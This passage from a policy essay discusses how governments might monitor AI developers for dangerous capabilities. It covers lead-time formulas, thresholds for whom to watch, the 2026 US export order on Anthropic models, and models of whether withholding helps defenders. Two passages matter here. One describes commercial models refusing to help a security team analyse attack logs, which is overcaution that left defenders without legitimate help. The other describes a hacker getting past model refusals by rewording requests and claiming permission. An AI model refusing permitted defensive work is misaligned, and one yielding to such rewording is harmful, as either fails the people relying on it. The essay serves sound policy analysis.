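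A capability that fails one of the conditions does not justify monitoring, however high its network score, and one with a low score may still justify it. In the invented table, capability 5 has the lowest score on the economic complexity index, but if it were coaching a novice through work on a biological weapon, developer E would still need monitoring. Capability 4 scores highest on both the index and the fitness method, but if it were proving theorems, monitoring developer A would prevent no harm. A difficulty score might give some indication of how long a capability will stay rare, though no published study seems to have checked this for AI.

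Which developers a monitor can reach depends on which government it works for. The US government can give Anthropic orders, but it can only ask Moonshot, a Chinese company, to cooperate. The Chinese government could do more. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that China has its own export controls and could restrict its companies' future models.

Monitoring only developers also misses people who make a model more capable after its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways to do this: using more computing for each answer, building better tools around the model, and adding restricted data such as undisclosed software flaws. In one of their examples, extra computing made a Qwen model with four billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They recommend overseeing cloud providers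 and companies that build systems on top of models, as well as developers. A monitor should therefore also watch developers that fall just short of a cutoff, because someone else may add what their models lack.

### How much warning a monitor gets

A count is useful only if it arrives while the capability is still rare:

useful lead time = catch-up time − delay in testing and reporting

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, and AISI published its Zero Energy result about three months later. If open-weight developers take four to seven months to catch up, a monitor that waited for AISI's result has one to four months left to act, while one that started from OpenAI's own "Critical" rating on 1 September has the full four to seven. The rating is too vague to fill in a cell, but it justifies starting to prepare.

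Open-weight developers leave much less time. Moonshot offered its last two large models through its own service for 11 or 12 days before publishing the weights, and people could have asked it to withhold them only during that time. For this purpose, that interval replaces the catch-up time in the formula.

| Model | First available | Government test result | Weights public | Useful lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
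| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 27 July | 11 − 7 = 4 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 8 December | 4 November | 12 − 46 = −34 days |

In July, UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 assessment four days before the model's weights came out. In December, AISI published its result for Kimi K3.1 Pro almost five weeks after that model's weights were released. The July assessment was only preliminary, though, while the December one used three new ranges, and AISI may have briefed the British government before publishing. Four days would also be very little time to change a foreign company's plans.

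Moonshot's own figures were available sooner. On release day, Constantin reported the company's exploit scores, which put the model far ahead of Kimi K3. Maier warned that outsiders could not check the company's numbers until it published the weights. But the July assessment shows that testers can run at least some cyber tests through Moonshot's service, so a quick check in late October was probably possible.

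The longest warning came from catch-up estimates. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the weights of a comparable model became public 148 days later, on 4 November. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, counted from 9 June, gives a range of 9 October to 9 January, which includes the actual date. A defender who began preparing in June had nearly five months before the weights were public, while one who waited for proof that an open-weight model had caught up had no time to prepare.

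### Weighing the two errors

A monitor can leave out a developer that has the capability, or watch one that lacks it. Call the costs of these errors M (for a missed holder) and W (for wasted watching). If a developer holds the capability with probability p, leaving it out costs p × M on average and watching it costs (1 − p) × W. Watching is the better choice when

p > W / (W + M)

The four developers in the earlier example have probabilities of 95%, 60%, 30% and 10% of holding dangerous capabilities. If missing a holder is 20 times as bad as watching a non-holder, the monitor should watch any developer with a probability above about 5%, which includes all four. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the monitor should watch only the first three.

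W depends on what watching involves. Asking a company for its test results does little harm, so a small probability is enough to justify it. Cutting off a company's customers is much more harmful, and if doing that to a non-holder were ten times as harmful as missing a holder, the threshold would be 91%, which only the first developer would exceed. A monitor therefore needs a low threshold for asking questions and running tests, and a much higher one for restrictions.

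M also varies between developers, because missing a holder that is about to publish its weights is much worse than missing one that keeps its model closed. If the monitor can watch only one more developer, it should compare developers by p × M rather than p alone. A developer with a 30% chance of holding the capability and an M of 10 comes before one with a 60% chance and an M of 2.

Blanks fit into the same rule. A blank is a probability that nobody has worked out yet, and entering it as a zero amounts to deciding not to watch. Even a failed test may not bring the probability low enough. Suppose that any holder's model would succeed on 20% of attempts and that non-holders always fail. A holder would then fail ten times in a row 10.7% of the time. For a developer that started at 30%, ten failures give

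(0.3 × 0.107) / (0.3 × 0.107 + 0.7) ≈ 4.4%

which is just under the 5% threshold. A developer that started at 60% would still be at about 14% after the same ten failures, so the monitor should keep watching it or pay for more attempts.

The passing score should also depend on which error is worse. If missing a developer that has the capability is worse than monitoring one that doesn't, one success in ten is a better cutoff than five in ten for deciding whom to monitor.

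Anthropic makes a similar tradeoff in the automatic filters that screen requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. It sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which makes false alarms less disruptive. A monitor could likewise begin with measures that are easy to reverse.

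### What companies and the US government tried in 2026

Anthropic sold one model in two forms, Mythos for vetted partners and Fable for everyone else, so ordinary customers lost only the help that the filters blocked. The company went further after the cryptography findings. Martin reported that Anthropic said on 8 December it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, after reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

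The government's order of 12 June to keep foreign nationals off Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was much blunter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or re-exporting either model, or transferring it within a country. Anthropic chose to shut the models down worldwide, which the order did not require, because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time.

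Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. Such access would shorten the delay in the lead-time formula.

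The letter's legal basis was new, and the scope of the law was still in dispute, even for an American company. The letter relied on a 2018 export-control law and on a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote access to software as outside export controls, and that Congress was considering a bill to bring it under them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

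The order also shows what can go wrong when a government acts without checking who else has the capability. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 also found them. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the government restricted one developer over a capability that at least three had.

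Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The government may also have worried more about the route past the safeguards than about those particular flaws, since Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access to nothing unique to Mythos. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Testing rival models on the same flaws before 12 June would have separated the worry about the flaws from the worry about the safeguards.

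Woodward and Rogoyski write that the order also affected allied countries, where businesses and government users lost access without warning and some firms had to stop work in the middle of tasks. They compare the order to the US government's power to deny GPS signals in a crisis, which led Europe to build its own satellite system despite decades of alliance. If monitoring a few American developers makes their foreign customers switch to open-weight models, monitors will have less to observe.

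### Whether withholding still makes sense

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited his résumé on a hacked server, and his prompts were often vague. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten policy violations, which he got around by rewording his requests and insisting he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. He wants governments to spend less effort on export bans and strong guardrails, and more on securing their own and private systems.

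AISI argues that the lag is still useful because defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Uren is probably right about the kind of hacking in his example. Many models can already help with partly automated attacks on badly secured companies, so restricting one of them would change little. But his title is about Mythos, and his conclusion about Mythos was premature. The hacker succeeded with models that anyone could sign up for, which did not include Mythos 5. When Uren wrote, on 26 June, no open-weight model was known to have completed The Last Ones, and the weights of a Mythos 5 equivalent did not appear until November.

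Uren's position has some historical support. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the policy failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Neither side thinks withholding will work forever, and both want better defences. They disagree about whether a few months' delay does enough good to outweigh its drawbacks.

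### Who is delayed, and for how long

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns that disagreement into a model. It has three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute, perhaps by theft, distillation or waiting for a rival's release. Each group finds one at a constant average rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model at once would therefore add

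q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can expect to have at time t, where q is how useful the model is to it.

In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, releasing the model would give the attackers 39% of its full benefit and the defenders 50%, so withholding it holds back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes at 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, because release then adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may have almost no other way to get such a model, so release would give them nearly the full benefit.

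The term "attackers" is thus too broad for deciding whether to withhold a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure matters a lot for Kimi K3, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. A state agency can easily obtain these, but the hacker in Addis Ababa would have to use a hosting company, which can monitor its customers.

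Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's response team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

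The model also shows how much depends on the speed of protection. Suppose chosen defenders get early access and put protection in place at an average rate μ per year, while everyone else gets the capability after τ years. The chance that a given defender is ready before both that date and the sophisticated attackers is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey sets τ to the date when the developer itself releases the model. A monitor could instead use the date when it expects an open-weight rival, as in the first three rows below. Those rows slightly understate the chance, because Commey's λ already includes rival releases.

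| Average time to put protection in place | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Window | Chance that the defender is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 5 months | 55% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 2 months | 32% |
| 24 months | 12.6 months | 5 months | 16% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

The five-month window is about as long as the one for Mythos 5. Losing three months to slow testing and reporting cuts the chance from 55% to 32%. Slow defenders do even worse, and in the last row, which is Commey's own example, the chance would be at most 11% however long the window. AISI's argument therefore holds for organisations that can fix their systems within months, but is much weaker for a small hospital with old software and no security staff.

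Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model under control, giving chosen defenders a head start before public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Keeping control came out best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share fell from 25% when attackers' access to substitutes was in the slowest quarter of its range to 13% when it was in the fastest, which is Uren's point. But it rose from 2.5% when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range to 38% when it was in the highest. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Control came out best in 32% of cases with a wider range and 8% with a narrower one.

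Nobody has measured the quantities that would settle this question. AISI's four to seven months is the time between two releases, and a spy who steals a model's weights does not have to wait for a release. There are no good figures for how many attackers would be able to act only if a model were released openly, or for how quickly access to a model leads to working protection. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that will pass on flaws found with AI to the organisations that must fix them, but the announcement did not include repair times. If Gold Eagle recorded when each organisation learned of a flaw and when it installed the fix, a monitor could replace Commey's 4.8 months with a measured figure.
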